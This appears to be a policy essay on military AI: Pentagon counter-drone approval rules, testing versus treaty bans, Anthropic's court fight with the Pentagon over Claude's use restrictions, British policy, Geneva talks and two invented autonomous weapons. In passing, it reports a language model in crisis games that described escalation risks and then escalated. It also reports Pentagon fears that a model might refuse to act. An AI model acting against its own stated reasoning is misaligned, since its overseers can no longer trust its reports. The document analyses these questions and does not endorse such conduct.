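The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for AI adoption at "wartime speed", as ARI notes. Its reasoning is that an army that adopts AI slowly may lose to one that adopts it faster. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, with an invader in the country, likewise wants to buy the most effective guidance systems as quickly as possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied this thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his September order, which gives lawyers 10 days to finish a review after they receive the required information and allows interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under the November version officials are to record any delay or denial as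 a "risk of inaction". Ten days is too short to produce a good test report, though long enough to read one, so the review depends heavily on what information the lawyers may insist on.

Delaying a weapon does harm, but how much and to whom depends on the weapon. Suppose a new interceptor would stop two more attack drones a night. Testing it for 30 days before using it would let 60 more drones through. But suppose an army plans to launch 20 drones a day to hunt vehicles in a town, and 1 in 20 would hit a civilian vehicle. The same delay would spare 30 civilian vehicles. Hegseth's order sensibly tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, but it also requires a signed explanation for every refusal. An official who has to justify refusals but not approvals has a reason to approve doubtful weapons, so legislators should ask for equally detailed records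 of both.

### Strict testing or prohibition

In his Carnegie study, Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them. He says that gutting them could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption, because trust will determine how widely armed forces use AI. On this view, careful testing can speed up adoption, since a unit that has seen a weapon fail may leave it unused, as Maven's first analysts did with their flickering detector.

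Cummings, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also prefers rigorous testing to outright bans, because AI has so many civilian uses. That reason is weak, since states have banned chemical weapons while letting industry use many of the same chemicals. But she also calls generative AI and AI agents highly unsuitable for weapons, which would rule out a system like Scout AI's no matter how well its demonstration went.

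The ICRC and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable ones and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Stop Killer Robots would prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The campaign and two human rights groups argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that widespread use of autonomous weapons could weaken long-standing legal restraints and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for unlawful killings.

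Much of this disagreement depends on what "unpredictable" means, since every weapon sometimes misses. If it means that users cannot say within reasonable limits what a weapon will hit in a given place, then testing is how to find out, and the two camps nearly agree. But when the evidence is missing, a prohibition keeps the weapon out of service until somebody shows that it is predictable, whereas supporters of rapid fielding would often deploy it and learn from use. The proposed ban on targeting people goes further, because it would apply even if a weapon's detector never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

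A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine a drone's target-recognition code only because its computer was not encrypted. Encryption is easy to add, so a state that wanted to hide a violation would use it.

ARI proposes an American law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The rule is easy to test, but time alone does not ensure a good decision. An Israeli officer described hurried checks in Gaza that lasted 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum.

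### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also refuse a use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in court that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Talks collapsed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

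Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepts the military must make operational decisions, and says Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The company also says the Pentagon's blacklisting was retaliation for its public stance on AI safety.

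The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to overrule the chain of command. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, so officials feared that a defence system relying on it might refuse to act at a critical moment. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law applied to its conduct regardless of motive. The dissenting judge, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

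In August, a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation of Anthropic under another law. In October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear its case. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems in the meantime.

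Anthropic and the Pentagon are both worried about predictability. Anthropic fears that Claude might attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon fears that it might refuse to attack when it should. The appeals court ruled on procurement law, so its decision is not evidence that Claude, or any model that replaces it, could safely control a weapon. To show that, the Pentagon would need tests that count both wrongful attacks and unexpected refusals.

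### Britain's debate

In 2023 a British defence minister told Parliament that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, according to Anews' *UK minister* (2023). He also said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules. By June, officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that people always choose targets. One of them, quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Armed forces minister Al Carns suggested that exceptional circumstances might require taking people out of the decision.

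David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which reported on his interview with The Guardian, he has changed his mind and now thinks AI can weigh whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians would die, within a moral framework that people design and supervise. Testers would have to judge that framework by what the weapon did, rather than by how well a language model discussed such factors, because one model in Payne's crisis games described the risks of escalation well and then escalated.

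The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey objects that less human supervision would put pressure on the rules for accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, which quotes her, also points out that "appropriate" is vague enough to mean almost anything. Britain could therefore let software choose targets without changing the wording of its policy. Another defence minister, Luke Pollard, repeated the promise of context-appropriate involvement after the November talks in Geneva, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. To find out whether the rule has changed, Parliament would have to ask which weapons may select targets without a person, and where.

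War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing. In August, Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so it can train its systems on combat data, but testers would still need images from the places where British forces expect to fight.

### The talks in Geneva

In September 2026 an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on elements for an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The text is not binding and does not specify what legal form an instrument should take. Human Rights Watch and its partners still considered it a sound basis for a treaty and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one.

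On 21 November the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and to have the experts recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the mandate says "develop". Stop Killer Robots called the decision a "watered-down mandate".

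The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty, and that Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept one. It also reports that Russia obstructed the talks and that the United States opposed binding rules. Ukraine's position shows that a country can want weapons quickly and still accept common limits on them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Until one is agreed, states will have to rely on existing law and national rules.

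### An interceptor over farmland

Suppose interceptor drones guard a power station surrounded by fields. Once the crew switches them on, software picks out attack drones within 10 kilometres and the interceptors ram them. The crew can call the interceptors back. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 10 kilometres in 200 seconds. One person could easily approve a single interception in that time, but approving 30 at six seconds each would take 180 seconds, leaving the last interceptors almost no time to reach their targets.

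Under the 2023 directive, this weapon would need testing and a legal review but would probably be exempt from senior review, because it attacks objects, has human supervisors, and defends a staffed site against a massed attack. The exemption covers only "installations with personnel", so an otherwise identical system at an unstaffed substation could need all the senior approvals.

The main danger to civilians is that the software attacks a crewed aircraft or that wreckage falls on someone. Closed airspace and empty fields reduce both risks, and testers can check whether the software ignores light aircraft and friendly drones. If rescue helicopters use the same airspace, the case for letting the software choose targets is much weaker, unless the crew can reliably switch it off before a helicopter arrives.

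### A drone hunting vehicles in a town

Suppose a drone with no link to an operator flies to a town, searches the streets for military lorries and attacks the first one it recognises. Almost every vehicle there is civilian, so most alerts from even a good detector would be wrong. Even a correct alert would not show who was standing beside the lorry.

None of the organisations has ruled on these two invented weapons, so the table applies their stated positions.

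| View | Interceptor over farmland | Drone searching a town | What could change the answer for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is costly | Approve on an interim basis and keep testing | Seek a quick decision, but refuse if lawyers find the use unlawful | Evidence that it would save many soldiers and that its use there is lawful |
| Strict testing | Approve within limits after trials with friendly drones and light aircraft | Refuse the search mode | Very few wrong selections on unarmed flights over many similar towns |
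| ICRC | Restrict to objects, in a set area and for a set time | Prohibit if users cannot foresee what it will hit | Targets with a signature that no civilian vehicle shares, away from civilians |
| Stop Killer Robots | Restrict, with a crew able to stop it | Prohibit for lack of meaningful control | A person who chooses each vehicle and can still call off the attack |

The proposed ban on targeting people might not cover the town drone, because the drone looks for vehicles, even though they have people in them. Whether an ICRC-style treaty would ban the drone would then depend on how the drafters defined "unpredictable".

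The British argument about exceptional circumstances fits the interceptor much better than the town drone. When 30 attack drones are approaching, people do not have time to choose each target. If a gun on a lorry is firing at soldiers in a town, the soldiers or a drone pilot can usually see and select it. The urgency is then a reason for reliable terminal guidance, not for letting software search the streets.

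An army could therefore accept the drone for attacks on a vehicle that an operator has just selected, but refuse its search mode. The approval should require the developer to remove that mode from the software. If the developer only switches it off, a unit under fire may switch it back on and use the drone over the town in a mode that nobody has approved.
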